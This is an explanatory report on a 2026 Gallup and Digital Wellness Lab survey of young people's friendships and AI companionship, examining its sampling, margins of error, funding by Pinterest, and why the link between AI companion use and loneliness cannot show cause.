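# The 2026 Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab Report on Friendship and AI Companionship Among Young People

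## The report and the ideas needed to read it

*Friendship in an Online-Offline World: Digital Life, Connection and Wellbeing* is a survey report about young people's friendships, online habits and wellbeing. Gallup, the American polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published it on 17 November 2026. They surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries that summer. Much of the report is about human friends and time spent online, but its most quoted result is about AI.

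According to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33 percent of the young people said they used AI for companionship, and they reported more loneliness than those who did not. Human friendship was far more common. In the median country (the middle of the 16 when ranked), 93 percent had a close friend they saw in person and 37 percent had a close friend they knew only online. Young people with good in-person friendships tended to rate their own lives higher. But those ratings were most strongly linked to household money, safety at home and the relationship with a parent or other caregiver, which have little to do with screens, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), an article on a local news site.

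George Gallup founded the polling company in 1935 as the American Institute of Public Opinion. Gallup is now a private, employee-owned firm in Washington, D.C., that sells management consulting as well as opinion research. Its best-known international project, the World Poll, covers more than 140 countries, far more than the 16 in this survey.

The Digital Wellness Lab opened in March 2021 and studies how interactive media affect the mental, social and emotional health of children and teenagers. It has ties to the hospital and Harvard Medical School, and it works closely with the industry it studies. Its *Five Years of Following the Science* lists advisory board seats at Snap, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Technology companies are among its donors, although the lab says it accepts no funding that could compromise its independence.

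### AI companionship, and the products people use for it

AI companionship means using any kind of AI product for company or friendship, rather than for information or advice. Gault reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, 82 percent had looked up information with it, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those shares add up to far more than 100 percent, so many people did more than one of these things.

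Young people may well use a chatbot for several purposes in the same conversation. A 17-year-old who asks what to do about a friend who has stopped replying to her messages is asking for advice. If she is still typing an hour later because she likes having somewhere to talk about her day, the conversation has started to look like company. On a survey, she has to decide which answer fits, and another teenager with the same habits might choose differently.

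Researchers also define AI companion use differently. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, describes AI companion users by a wider set of habits, including seeking companionship when lonely, amusing oneself, sharing thoughts and experiences, and asking for advice about relationships or life choices. Gallup puts advice in a separate category. Two accurate surveys can therefore produce very different totals for "AI companions."

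The products fall into two groups. The first is companion apps, which are built for an ongoing relationship with an AI character that users can give traits and a personality. The usual examples are Character.AI and Replika. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for sensible use of digital media, defines companion apps as platforms designed to serve as "digital friends" (cited in Fortune, 2025). AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Replika and Character.AI each have tens of millions of users, and that Xiaoice, a chatbot Microsoft launched in 2014, has chatted with more than 660 million people.

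A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot for many tasks, including explaining, drafting, coding and planning trips. The companies that make these assistants did not design them as companions, but Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) notes that people have formed companion-like relationships with them. The companies say such use is rare.

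People who start using AI for practical tasks can gradually come to use it for company. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, identified as Vera, who began using AI in 2023 for small tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Vera is twice the age of anyone in the Gallup survey, and romance is an extreme case, but her account shows why a list of installed companion apps would miss some people who use AI for company.

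It also makes companionship harder to measure. People open Replika mostly for the relationship, so its user count roughly measures how many people seek company from a machine. Researchers can learn almost nothing about companionship from ChatGPT's user count, so they have to ask people what they use it for or read what they typed.

### Loneliness and being alone

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking the connection one wants. An observer can see whether someone is alone, but researchers have to ask people whether they feel lonely. Someone can spend a whole Saturday alone with a book without feeling lonely, and a student in a full dormitory can feel lonely every night because the connections available are not the ones she wants.

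The Child Mind Institute, an American children's mental health organisation, found that lonely teenagers and their less lonely peers reported nearly identical levels of digital connection, according to The White Hatter's *Digitally Connected but Lonely?* (2026). Their loneliness therefore can't be explained simply by a lack of online contact. Even so, 72 percent of the teenagers said that doing things together online helped them feel connected.

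This matters for AI because a chatbot offers nearly unlimited contact, at any hour. Since loneliness is a feeling, a chatbot could in principle reduce it with no other person present. It could also occupy a user for an entire evening and leave them as lonely as before. The number of hours a user spends chatting doesn't show which of these happened.

Loneliness was already a public health concern before chatbots became part of the discussion. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025) cites the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness and a 2025 World Health Organization report. A finding that links loneliness to AI was bound to attract attention, and it is easy to misread.

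### Why the survey cannot show cause

The Gallup survey is cross-sectional, meaning the researchers questioned each person once. Such data can show that loneliness and AI companionship are correlated, but not which came first or whether either caused the other.

At least three explanations fit the link between loneliness and AI use. Loneliness may lead young people to turn to AI. Talking to AI may make them lonelier, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Or something else, such as an unhappy home or a recent move, may cause both. Gault quotes the researchers as acknowledging all of these possibilities and saying that their findings could not distinguish between them.

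An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the raw comparison can be. Imagine 1,000 young people, of whom 300 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try AI for company, and so do a quarter of the other 700. Of the 325 users, 150 are lonely, or 46 percent. Of the 675 non-users, 150 are also lonely, or 22 percent. Users are about twice as likely to be lonely, even though AI has had no effect on anyone in the example. The whole gap exists because lonely people were more likely to try AI. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from what joining does to people.

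If the chatbot helps and 30 of the 150 lonely users stop being lonely, the rate among users falls to 37 percent, which is still well above 22 percent. So a survey could find that AI users are lonelier whether AI is making people less lonely or doing harm.

Researchers can narrow the possible explanations by comparing similar people. If lonely people are also poorer, for example, researchers can compare poor chatbot users with poor non-users. Statistical adjustments do something similar for many traits at once. These methods account only for traits that the survey measured well, and adjusting for traits such as age and country cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

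Surveying the same people again a year later would help establish the order of events, but people's lives change for many reasons in a year, and one event coming before another doesn't prove that it caused it. According to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the report, a further stage of the project is due in early 2027 and will look in more detail at young people's experiences.

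### What surveys, usage records and experiments each add

A survey is the only practical way to learn how many people in many countries say they use AI for company, and how they feel. It also includes people who do not use AI, who are missing from a technology company's own data. But the results depend on what people remember, how they understand the questions and what they are willing to admit.

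Usage records are logs of what people typed into a chatbot, so they do not depend on memory. Software usually sorts them into topics. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection accounted for only 1.9 percent of messages, while practical guidance made up 28.8 percent.

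Next to Gallup's 33 percent, 1.9 looks like a contradiction. It mostly isn't one, because the two figures count different things. Gallup counted people, while the ChatGPT researchers counted messages. Suppose that 100 people send 100 messages each, and that 33 of them use six of those messages for company. A third of the people have then used AI for companionship, and it accounts for about 2 percent of the traffic. (The groups differ too: ChatGPT's users are of all ages, and the records leave out Character.AI and every other companion app.)

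Chat logs are also incomplete. They contain what someone wrote, but not whether she had friends over that evening or felt better afterwards. Some researchers therefore combine logs with surveys. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a news article, describes a study in which Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues matched Character.AI users' chats with their survey answers. People who turned to the chatbots for companionship tended to report lower wellbeing. The chats are better evidence of what users did than survey answers alone, but the link with wellbeing is still a correlation, so the invented example of the 1,000 young people applies here too.

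Only an experiment deals with selection directly. Researchers choose at random who uses the chatbot. With enough participants, each group has about the same share of lonely people, poor people and people with difficult parents, and the groups are also similar in traits that nobody thought to measure. If one group then ends up lonelier, the most likely reason is the difference in chatbot use. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of giving up AI assistants, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using them for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group ended up less lonely.

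Even so, that result does not apply directly to the Gallup finding. About 84 percent of the participants named productivity as their most frequent use of AI, so the experiment provides evidence mostly about using an assistant for work and study, and very little about companionship. Experiments can establish cause, but only for the people who took part, the product they used and the period studied. This one lasted a few weeks, while a friendship, or a habit that replaces one, can develop over years.

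### Supplement or substitute

Interest in these numbers comes from a disagreement about how AI companionship affects human friendship. One view is that it supplements friendship, so people keep the friends they have and get something extra, or get some company when no friend is available. Axios lists several versions of this view, including that chatbots can reach people with few other options, such as isolated older adults, and that they can act as "training wheels" for human conversation. On this view, a shy teenager practices with a chatbot and then does better in conversations at school.

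The opposing view is that AI is a substitute for human company, taking time or meeting emotional needs that would otherwise have gone to people. James Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines" in remarks reported by Fox News. This can happen even if users prefer human company, simply because a chatbot is easier. A friend may be busy or bored, or want to talk about her own problems, and chatbot users don't have to deal with any of this.

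In the Elon survey, 59 percent said they would rather have a conversation with friends or family than with their AI companion, and 11 percent preferred the AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. That counts against the idea that most users have given up on people, but it is weak evidence of how they spend their time, because someone can sincerely prefer to be with friends and still spend the evening on a phone.

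The better test is whether time with other people changes when AI use changes. If AI company is a supplement, people who take it up should see their friends as much as before, or more. If it is a substitute, they should see their friends less, and those who stop using it should see them more again. Zhao and colleagues found something like substitution even when people used AI for ordinary tasks rather than company. During two weeks without AI, participants asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from the assistant.

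Both effects can occur at once in different people. Research on internet use offers a hint of this. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) describes more negative effects of internet use among people who report being highly socially active. This pattern is consistent with time online displacing time with others, since people with full social lives have more of that time to lose. A chatbot may have little to replace for a teenager with nobody to call, though it might weaken her motivation to find someone.

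In Gallup's data, young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. This could mean that sociable people who are at ease online add a chatbot to their many contacts, or that people who lack company nearby look for it online, including from AI. The report says that the pattern does not establish which explanation is correct.

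## How the survey was done, and who paid for it

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab questioned 15,925 people between 28 May and 21 August 2026. They used online samples in 14 countries and face-to-face samples in the other two, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*. Gault calls the survey online, which is mostly true, and puts the number of people at "more than 16,000", which is slightly too high.

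Press coverage names 11 of the 16 countries but doesn't identify the two that were surveyed face to face. Gault mentions Australia, Brazil, Canada, Italy, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Век adds France, Germany and Spain. All of the 11 except Brazil are rich, so even a perfect survey of them would reveal little about young people in poor countries.

The twelve weeks of fieldwork ran from the end of the school year into the summer holidays for many students in Europe and North America, while Australian students spent most of that time in class. Students who see their friends every day at school may see much less of them during the holidays and spend more time on their phones, so the timing of the holidays could also explain some of the differences between countries.

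### Where the respondents came from

The two face-to-face samples were probability samples, meaning everyone in the target population had a known chance of selection. Interviewers typically draw such a sample by randomly choosing areas, then households, then one person in each household.

The 14 online samples were nonprobability samples, which usually come from panels of people who sign up to answer surveys for money or points. Nobody can calculate the chance a particular 17-year-old in Madrid had of being invited, because it depended on whether she had joined a panel.

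The coverage doesn't name the company that supplied the online respondents. *Pulse AI Chatbots Survey Questions May 2026* (2026), a separate survey by the Digital Wellness Lab, gives some idea of how paid panels work. In the instructions, the Lab warns participants that it uses "attention check" questions to catch bots and invalid answers, that anyone who fails them won't be paid, and that it will report the failure to the survey company. Such checks are harder to trust now that software can read a question and pick the sensible answer.

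Panels are awkward for studying online life. Their members are online enough to have found a panel and have time to fill in questionnaires, so they may well use chatbots more than other people their age. They may also be more or less lonely than their peers.

Pollsters commonly correct a lopsided sample with quotas or weights. A quota might close the survey to young women once enough have answered, while weighting makes each answer from an underrepresented group count for more. Both methods make the sample resemble the population in age, gender or region, but they don't help much if 17-year-old girls on the panel use chatbots more than 17-year-old girls who would never join a panel. The articles about the Gallup survey don't describe its quotas or weights.

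They also don't explain how the researchers handled parental consent for respondents under 18. This could affect the results as well as the ethics. If a parent had to approve, teenagers who barely speak to their parents were probably less likely to take part, and the relationship with a parent or caregiver is among the factors most strongly linked to how respondents rated their lives.

Using two methods may also affect how openly teenagers answer sensitive questions. A 16-year-old alone with a phone may be more willing to admit to talking to a chatbot for company, or to feeling unsafe at home, than one being interviewed by a stranger while his mother is in the next room. If the two countries surveyed face to face have unusually low figures on a sensitive question, embarrassment could be part of the reason.

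### How precise the figures are

Spread evenly, 15,925 respondents come to about 995 per country. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of people who give a certain answer and n is the number of people who respond. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters normally use that value. With 995 people, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/995) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way. If researchers drew 100 such samples, about 95 of them would land within 3.1 points of the true figure.

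Results about people who use AI for companionship are less precise because they come from fewer respondents. If 33 percent of a country's 995 respondents are users, that is about 328 people, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. Comparing two countries combines the uncertainty of both, so their users would have to differ by almost 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Splitting a country's full sample by single year of age leaves about 124 people in each group, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so a claim about, say, 15-year-olds in Italy would be very uncertain.

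These margins are best cases, because weighting usually widens them by making the result depend more heavily on some people's answers than on others'. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,000 American adults through online panels and reported a margin of 3.68 points after allowing for weights, compared with 3.1 from the formula alone. That made its survey about as precise as an unweighted sample of 710 people. If weighting had the same effect on Gallup's data, the margin for a whole country would grow from 3.1 to 3.7 points, and the margin for AI companionship users from 5.4 to 6.4.

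A bigger worry is that the formula assumes random selection, and the online samples weren't randomly selected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten young people in some country would ever join a survey panel, and that 33 percent of them use AI for company, compared with 25 percent of other young people. The true figure for the country's young people is then just under 26 percent, but a survey of panel members will land somewhere near 33 percent whether it includes 995 people or 100,000. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias. The real gap could be smaller or run the other way, and the margin of error doesn't measure it.

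A random sample of 15,925 people would have a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, but the size of this sample doesn't justify trusting the survey's measurements of AI companionship to within a point.

### How the country figures became one figure

The survey's friendship figures are country medians, so Poland has the same weight as the United States, which has about nine times as many people. Medians also keep one or two unusual countries from skewing the result.

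A median can differ a lot from an average. If the shares in five countries were 20, 25, 33, 50 and 60 percent, the median would be 33 and the average about 38. Medians for different questions may also come from different countries, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the size of any real group. For example, subtracting the 37 percent with a close online-only friend from the 93 percent with a close in-person friend doesn't give the share of people whose close friends are all in-person.

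Gault presents the 33 percent for AI companionship as a share of respondents and doesn't say whether it is also a median. Either way, it isn't an estimate for all young people in the world, and it is an estimate for the 16 countries combined only if the researchers weighted each country by its population.

### What the researchers asked

The coverage reports the answers to the survey's questions but not their exact wording, which is a serious gap for AI companionship. Gault reports that the researchers graded users' AI companionship as high, medium or low in quality, but doesn't say how recently or how much someone had to use AI for companionship to be counted. A 19-year-old who once told ChatGPT about a bad date might count the same as someone who talks to a Replika character every night. The researchers did ask how often people used AI in general, with answers ranging from not at all in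 the past month to at least once a day.

Translation adds to the uncertainty. The English word "companionship" suggests a relationship, while the Spanish *compañía* can mean just having someone around. If translators chose a milder word in one country, more people there would probably say yes.

According to Век, the researchers distinguished three kinds of human friendship: those with face-to-face contact, those that began in person and continued mostly online, and those that existed only online. A simple contrast between online and offline friends can easily miss the second kind, such as the friendship of someone who moves to another city and messages her old classmate every day.

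The researchers also sorted friendships into high, medium and low quality, and Век describes the high-quality ones as supportive and close. It's unclear from the articles whether respondents chose the grade themselves or the researchers calculated it from several answers. Gault quotes the researchers' warning that readers should compare ratings of AI with ratings of friends "cautiously", since people may expect different things from each. For example, someone may be impressed when a chatbot remembers an exam date but simply expect a friend to remember it.

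Researchers can measure loneliness with one direct question or several indirect ones. A common measure, the three-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated from others. Some people who wouldn't call themselves lonely will admit to feeling left out, so the choice of question can change how many people are counted as lonely. The articles on the Gallup survey don't specify which approach the researchers took. Век reports the share of respondents with pronounced loneliness, so the researchers must have used a cutoff, but the article doesn't give it.

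The life evaluation question used a 10-point scale similar to the one in Gallup's World Poll, which asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. The coverage doesn't confirm that young people got the same question. The household finance question also relied on respondents' judgment of how comfortably their family managed, so two families on the same income could end up in different groups.

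*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* notes that the researchers used a screening questionnaire for anxiety and depression. The results are not clinical diagnoses; clinicians use such questionnaires to decide who needs a proper assessment. The article doesn't name the questionnaire, but a widely used example, the PHQ-4, has four questions about how often someone has had problems such as feeling nervous or down in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 6 or more out of 12 counts as moderate or severe. A student could reach that score during a bad two weeks of exams.

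The researchers built their own measure of digital attachment by combining the time a person spent on their most-used platform, their online activity in bed at night and how often they felt lost without a phone. Only the last is clearly about attachment. Someone who spends four hours a day messaging a boyfriend abroad, often from bed because of the time difference, would score high on the other two. Late nights online may also result from anxiety, since people who can't sleep often reach for their phones. Part of any link between digital attachment and poor mental health could therefore come from how the researchers built the measure.

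### Pinterest's role

The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the study, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*. Pinterest runs an app where people search for images and save them as ideas, and its *Powered by partnership* (2026) describes the fund as backing people and organisations that support young people's emotional wellbeing. The title of Gallup's landing page for the report, "Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch", also points to the company's involvement, although the short description beneath it doesn't mention Pinterest.

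The coverage doesn't specify how much money the fund gave, whether it covered the whole cost, or whether anyone at Pinterest commented on the questions or the draft. Gallup was more explicit about an earlier survey of social connections in seven countries, which it called "Meta-commissioned". Gallup and Meta consulted academic advisers together from the start of that project through the writing of the report. The word "support" could mean that Pinterest had a similar role here or that it only provided money.

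Pinterest and the Lab had worked together before. In June 2023 they launched the Inspired Internet Pledge, a call for technology companies to make the internet safer and healthier, especially for young people. Pinterest's *The Inspired Internet Pledge* (2023) credits the Lab with creating it "in collaboration with Pinterest". According to Social Media Today, each company that signs writes its own commitments, which the Lab manages and publishes so that the public can hold the companies accountable. The Lab therefore helps hold Pinterest to its commitments while working on a study that Pinterest's fund supports.

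Pinterest also has a commercial interest in the subject. Hutchinson (2026), in *Pinterest promotes its role in teen wellbeing*, describes a marketing campaign that presents the app as a way to find things to do offline, in contrast to platforms that keep people scrolling. Pinterest's *The wellbeing edit* (2026), a September press release, uses the heading "Pinterest for doing, not scrolling". Two months later, the Gallup report linked in-person friendship to higher life evaluations and short-video scrolling to lower ones. Both findings suit Pinterest's marketing, especially as its rivals include TikTok and Instagram.

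That doesn't make the findings wrong. Some of the others were less useful to Pinterest, which calls itself a search and discovery platform. For example, the report found no noticeable link between searching for information online and life evaluation. The Lab's interest in these subjects also predates this report. Its plans for 2025 included surveys on how young people form online connections and how teenagers use AI to build relationships.

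The Digital Wellness Lab's independence policy also says that the lab does no "research for hire" and doesn't evaluate or endorse particular products. The lab's *New White Paper*, which is about a different project, describes contributions from the lab's supporters as "unrestricted research funding", which normally means that the recipient decides how to spend the money. It's unclear whether the Pinterest grant worked this way. A grant for a single survey would tie Pinterest more closely to the research than a general donation would, even if the company never saw a draft.

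A sponsor can benefit without altering the data, because the choice of questions and headline affects what the public hears. The best protection is for researchers to publish the whole questionnaire and every result. For the AI companionship figures, the sponsorship is a smaller concern than the panels and the missing question wording. Pinterest's campaign was about scrolling and offline life, and it would gain little from a high or low number of young people with AI companions.

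### The next phase

The follow-up study, with results expected in early 2027, could fill some of these gaps, though the article in Век doesn't describe the study's method. Long interviews could show what respondents meant when they said they used AI for companionship, and whether a teenager in Poland meant the same thing as one in Australia.

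## Who uses AI for companionship

Young people were much more likely to use AI for practical help than for company. Gault reports that 82 percent of respondents had used it to look up information, 68 percent to ask for advice and 33 percent as a companion.

The groups overlap a lot. Since 82 and 68 percent add up to 150, at least 50 percent of respondents must have done both. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 percent had used AI for both information and companionship, which is almost half of the companionship users. These minimums hold only if the figures are shares of all respondents combined, not country medians. The real overlap is probably much larger, because most teenagers who use AI for companionship have probably also asked it a factual question.

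Between 1 and 33 percent used AI for both advice and companionship, and the totals don't allow a narrower estimate. If nearly everyone who used AI for company also asked it for advice, much of the companionship might consist of long conversations about parents, exams and boyfriends.

### What the 33 percent measures

The 33 percent is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who had never used AI. *Друзей заменяют алгоритмы?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab, also gives it as a share of participants. At least 82 percent of respondents had used AI, since that many had used it to look something up, so between 33 and 40 percent of AI users had tried it for companionship.

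It's less clear how much use the figure represents. Gault writes in one place that 33 percent "said they had an AI companion" and in another that they had used AI as one. The first wording suggests a relationship that lasts for weeks or months, while the second could include someone who turned to AI on one bad evening. SecurityLab describes the same 33 percent as having used AI for friendly conversation, which is looser still. None of these descriptions gives a minimum amount of use, so the safest reading is that a third of respondents had used AI for company to some extent.

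That is too little evidence to say that a third of young people "rely" on AI for companionship. Someone who relies on a chatbot goes back to it regularly and would struggle without it, or at least miss it. To measure that, researchers would have to ask how often people turn to AI for company and what they would do without it. A student who talked to ChatGPT every night for two weeks after a breakup and hasn't since may have relied on it then, but she doesn't now. Gallup's landing page uses the more modest phrase "emerging AI companionship".

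### Daily users

The survey is also said to have found that 50 percent of daily AI users use it for companionship. This figure is less well documented than the 33 percent, as neither Gault's article nor SecurityLab's includes it, although both give the shares for information, advice and companionship.

A companionship rate of 50 percent among daily AI users is compatible with an overall rate of 33 percent. For example, if 300 out of 1,000 young people use AI every day and half of them use it for companionship, that is 150 people. The overall rate means 330 companionship users in total, so the other 180 must come from the 700 people who use AI less often or not at all, which is about 26 percent of that group. In this example, daily users are almost twice as likely as the others to use AI for companionship, but they make up only 45 percent of the people who do.

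The 30 percent is an assumption. Gault's country figures for daily use run from about 20 to almost 40 percent, and the results change quite a bit over that range if the 33 and 50 percent stay fixed:

| Share of young people who use AI daily | Companionship use among everyone else | Daily users as a share of all companionship users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 percent | 26 percent | 45 percent |
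| 40 percent | 22 percent | 61 percent |

This limits how many young people could be talking to an AI for company every day. In the 30 percent case, it is at most 15 percent of all young people, less than half of the headline figure. The other 18 percent counted in that figure don't use AI daily for anything. The true share may be below 15 percent, because someone who uses ChatGPT for homework every day may have talked to it for company only once.

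Daily users may have a higher rate of companionship use partly because they have more conversations that could turn into companionship. Suppose that every conversation with an AI has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so, whoever is having it. Someone who has one conversation a week would have about a 10 percent chance of this happening at least once in a year, and someone who has one every day would have a 52 percent chance, even if both were equally attached to AI. Heavy use may also draw people into a relationship, as with the woman in Tait's article who started by talking about dog food and ended up in a romance with Claude.

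Using AI for companionship could also lead to daily use, since someone who likes talking to a chatbot in the evening may start doing it every day. Asking how many days in the past week someone had used AI specifically for company would help separate these explanations.

### Differences between countries

Young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI least. According to Gault, about 20 percent of them used it at least once a day, compared with around 35 percent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 percent in Brazil. Nearly half of the young people in these three countries had used it only a few times or not at all in the past month.

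The gap between Brazil and the United States is almost 20 percentage points, which is much too large to be random error. With about 995 respondents in each country, chance would normally account for a difference of up to about 4 points. Brazil differs from Japan and Italy by only about 5 points, so their order is less certain.

This result is slightly odd, given that American companies make ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. School holidays don't explain it very well, although students have less homework to give a chatbot in July. Italian schools close in early June, so most of the fieldwork fell in the Italian holidays, and daily use there was still around 35 percent. Schools in England stay open until late July, but British use was low.

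The samples may explain part of the difference between countries. Internet access is less even in Brazil than in the United States, so young Brazilians who join an online survey panel could be less representative of their peers than young Americans who do. In that case the Brazilian figure would be too high. This is unlikely to explain Japan's figure, though, because nearly all young people there are online.

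These figures include AI use of every kind, and the coverage doesn't give the share of young people using AI for companionship in any single country. Daily use is a poor substitute for that share. At the illustration's rates of 50 percent for daily users and 26 percent for everyone else, a country where 20 percent of young people use AI daily, as in the United States, would have nearly 31 percent using it for companionship. A country where 40 percent use it daily, roughly as in Brazil, would have nearly 36 percent. Doubling the share of daily users adds only about 5 points, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance in a survey of this size.

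If companionship use differs a lot between countries, something other than how often people use AI probably explains it. The cause might be which products are popular in each country, how embarrassing it is to admit to talking to a chatbot, or how translators worded the question. Young Brazilians use AI twice as often as young Americans, but that doesn't mean they are twice as likely to have an AI companion.

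The press accounts also don't break down AI companionship by gender or age, so they don't show whether it is mainly a habit of teenage boys, for example, or of the youngest respondents. The overall figure of 33 percent is consistent with equal rates among young men and young women, but also with rates of 43 and 23 percent in two groups of equal size. Age could matter a lot, because the survey covers both 15-year-olds who live with their parents and 22-year-olds with their own jobs and flats.

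### Young people with online-only friends

Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, which is the clearest pattern in the coverage. Gault doesn't say how much more likely they were, and he quotes the researchers' caution that the finding does not establish "whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships".

A lack of in-person friends can't be the main explanation for most of these young people. In the report, 37 percent of respondents had a close online-only friend, but only 4 percent had close online relationships and no friend they saw in person. If those figures describe the same kinds of friendship, almost nine in ten young people with a close online-only friend also had an in-person friend.

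They may still want more company than they get. In the same article, 68 percent of those with close online friends said they would like to spend more time with friends in real life. For example, a 16-year-old may have an in-person best friend who lives two bus rides away, but spend most evenings talking with people on Discord and a character on Replika.

Time spent online could also explain why young people with online-only friends use AI for companionship more often. Someone who is online for six hours a day has more opportunities to meet people there and to try a chatbot, even if neither leads to the other. Comparing people who spend similar amounts of time online would test this. If those with online-only friends still used AI for companionship more often, time alone wouldn't explain the difference.

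The two groups may also overlap. A person who talks to the same AI character every day might count it as a close friend known only through the internet, unless the question made clear that friends had to be human. The overlap is probably small, but the question's wording would show whether such answers were possible.

Whatever the cause, young people who use AI for company differ from those who don't in the kinds of human friends they have. Any comparison of the two groups, including of their loneliness, has to allow for that difference.

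### How users rate the companionship

Young people who used AI for companionship also rated its quality. Almost half of the Australian users rated it high, compared with 12 percent of the Polish users, according to Gault. In most countries, a medium rating was more common than either a high or a low one.

The other 88 percent of Polish users gave medium or low ratings, but Gault doesn't report how many gave each, and they were not necessarily unhappy. Someone who thinks a chatbot is fine for passing the time might choose "medium" and keep using it.

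The gap of around 35 points between Australia and Poland is too large to be explained by random error. Even if only a third of the respondents in each country rated their AI companionship, chance would normally produce a gap of no more than 6 or 7 points. But the gap may reflect differences in how people use rating scales, since people in some countries are more willing to choose the top answer rather than one near the middle. If young Poles also gave their human friends unusually low ratings, the difference would have more to do with how Poles answer surveys than with how they feel about chatbots.

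The ratings also depend on who gave them. If only 15 percent of young people in one country use AI for company, most of them enthusiasts with a favourite character, and 45 percent in another have tried it, many only once or twice out of curiosity, the first country would probably have higher ratings. Yet a larger share of young people in the second might be getting something valuable from it. For example, if half of the users in the first country and a fifth in the second give a high rating, that is 7.5 percent of all young people in the first and 9 percent in the second. Without companionship rates for Australia and Poland, there is no way to tell whether something like this explains their ratings.

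The medium ratings are perhaps the more useful finding. In most countries, users seem to think AI companionship is all right. This doesn't fit well with the idea that young people generally see AI as a wonderful replacement for friends, or with the idea that those who try it find it worthless.

Almost half of Australian users rated their AI companionship as high quality. Век reports that 41 percent of respondents gave the same rating to their friendship with someone they saw in person. This comparison does not by itself show that young Australians find chatbots better company than people.

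The researchers warn that people may expect different things from chatbots and friends. A chatbot could therefore get a higher rating than a friendship because its user expects less of it. For example, a kind answer at two in the morning may be all someone wants from a chatbot, but few people would call a friendship high quality for that alone.

The ratings also come from different groups of people. Nearly everyone in the survey had a close in-person friend to rate, including people whose friendships were mediocre, but only those who had used AI for company could rate that experience. People who disliked the idea of talking to a chatbot never tried it, so the results exclude their low opinions. The 41 percent figure covers all 16 countries, so it is weak evidence of how Australians rate their friends.

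The comparison would be fairer if people who have both a friend and an AI companion answered the same specific questions about each, such as whom they told about the last thing that really upset them and whether it helped.

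## Loneliness among young people who use AI for companionship

Young people who used AI for companionship reported more loneliness than those who didn't, according to Gault and SecurityLab. Neither article gives the size of the difference, and the rest of the coverage has no percentages for either group.

The survey is large enough that a gap could be statistically reliable even if it were too small for a teacher to notice across several classes. If the respondents were a random sample and 33 percent of them were users, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points.

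The two articles also describe the result slightly differently. Gault refers to "higher levels of loneliness", which could mean a higher average score. SecurityLab writes that users more often reported feeling socially isolated, which suggests that a larger share of them felt this way. An average can rise because many users feel slightly lonelier or because a few feel much lonelier, which are different problems.

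The coverage doesn't break the result down by how often people used AI for company or how highly they rated it. Even a clear pattern by frequency would be hard to interpret. If nightly users were lonelier than occasional users, talking to AI more often might have made them lonelier, or lonelier people might talk to it more often.

According to Век, 42 percent of respondents with very high digital attachment reported pronounced loneliness, compared with 20 percent of those with low attachment. These figures compare people by their phone and online habits, so they don't show how common loneliness is among young people who use AI for companionship. Someone can be very attached to a phone without ever having talked to a chatbot.

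It's also unclear whether the researchers adjusted the AI result for anything, so it may be only the raw gap between AI users and non-users. Gault mentions an adjustment for country, gender, age, how urban an area is and the relationship with a parent or caregiver, but it applies to the finding that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no close friendships of any kind. Век mentions another adjustment, for the link between short videos and life evaluation.

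In a passage quoted by Gault, the researchers wrote that they could not tell from their data if loneliness leads young people to AI, if using AI for company "influences" their social lives, or if something else lies behind the link. Since "influences" could mean either harm or help, their statement leaves four explanations possible.

### How the gap can appear when AI has no effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of young people are lonely. Of the lonely ones, 45 percent use AI for companionship, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 young people, that gives:

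| | Use AI for companionship | Don't use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| Not lonely | 196 | 504 | 700 |
| Total | 331 | 669 | 1,000 |

Overall, 33 percent use AI for companionship, the same as in the survey. The share of users who are lonely is

(0.30 × 0.45) / (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.28) = 0.135 / 0.331 = 0.41

or 41 percent. Among non-users it is 165 out of 669, or 25 percent. That is a gap of 16 points, and AI has changed nobody's loneliness. The whole gap is a selection effect. (Most users in the example aren't lonely at all, so "AI users are lonely" would be a poor summary even of a gap this wide.)

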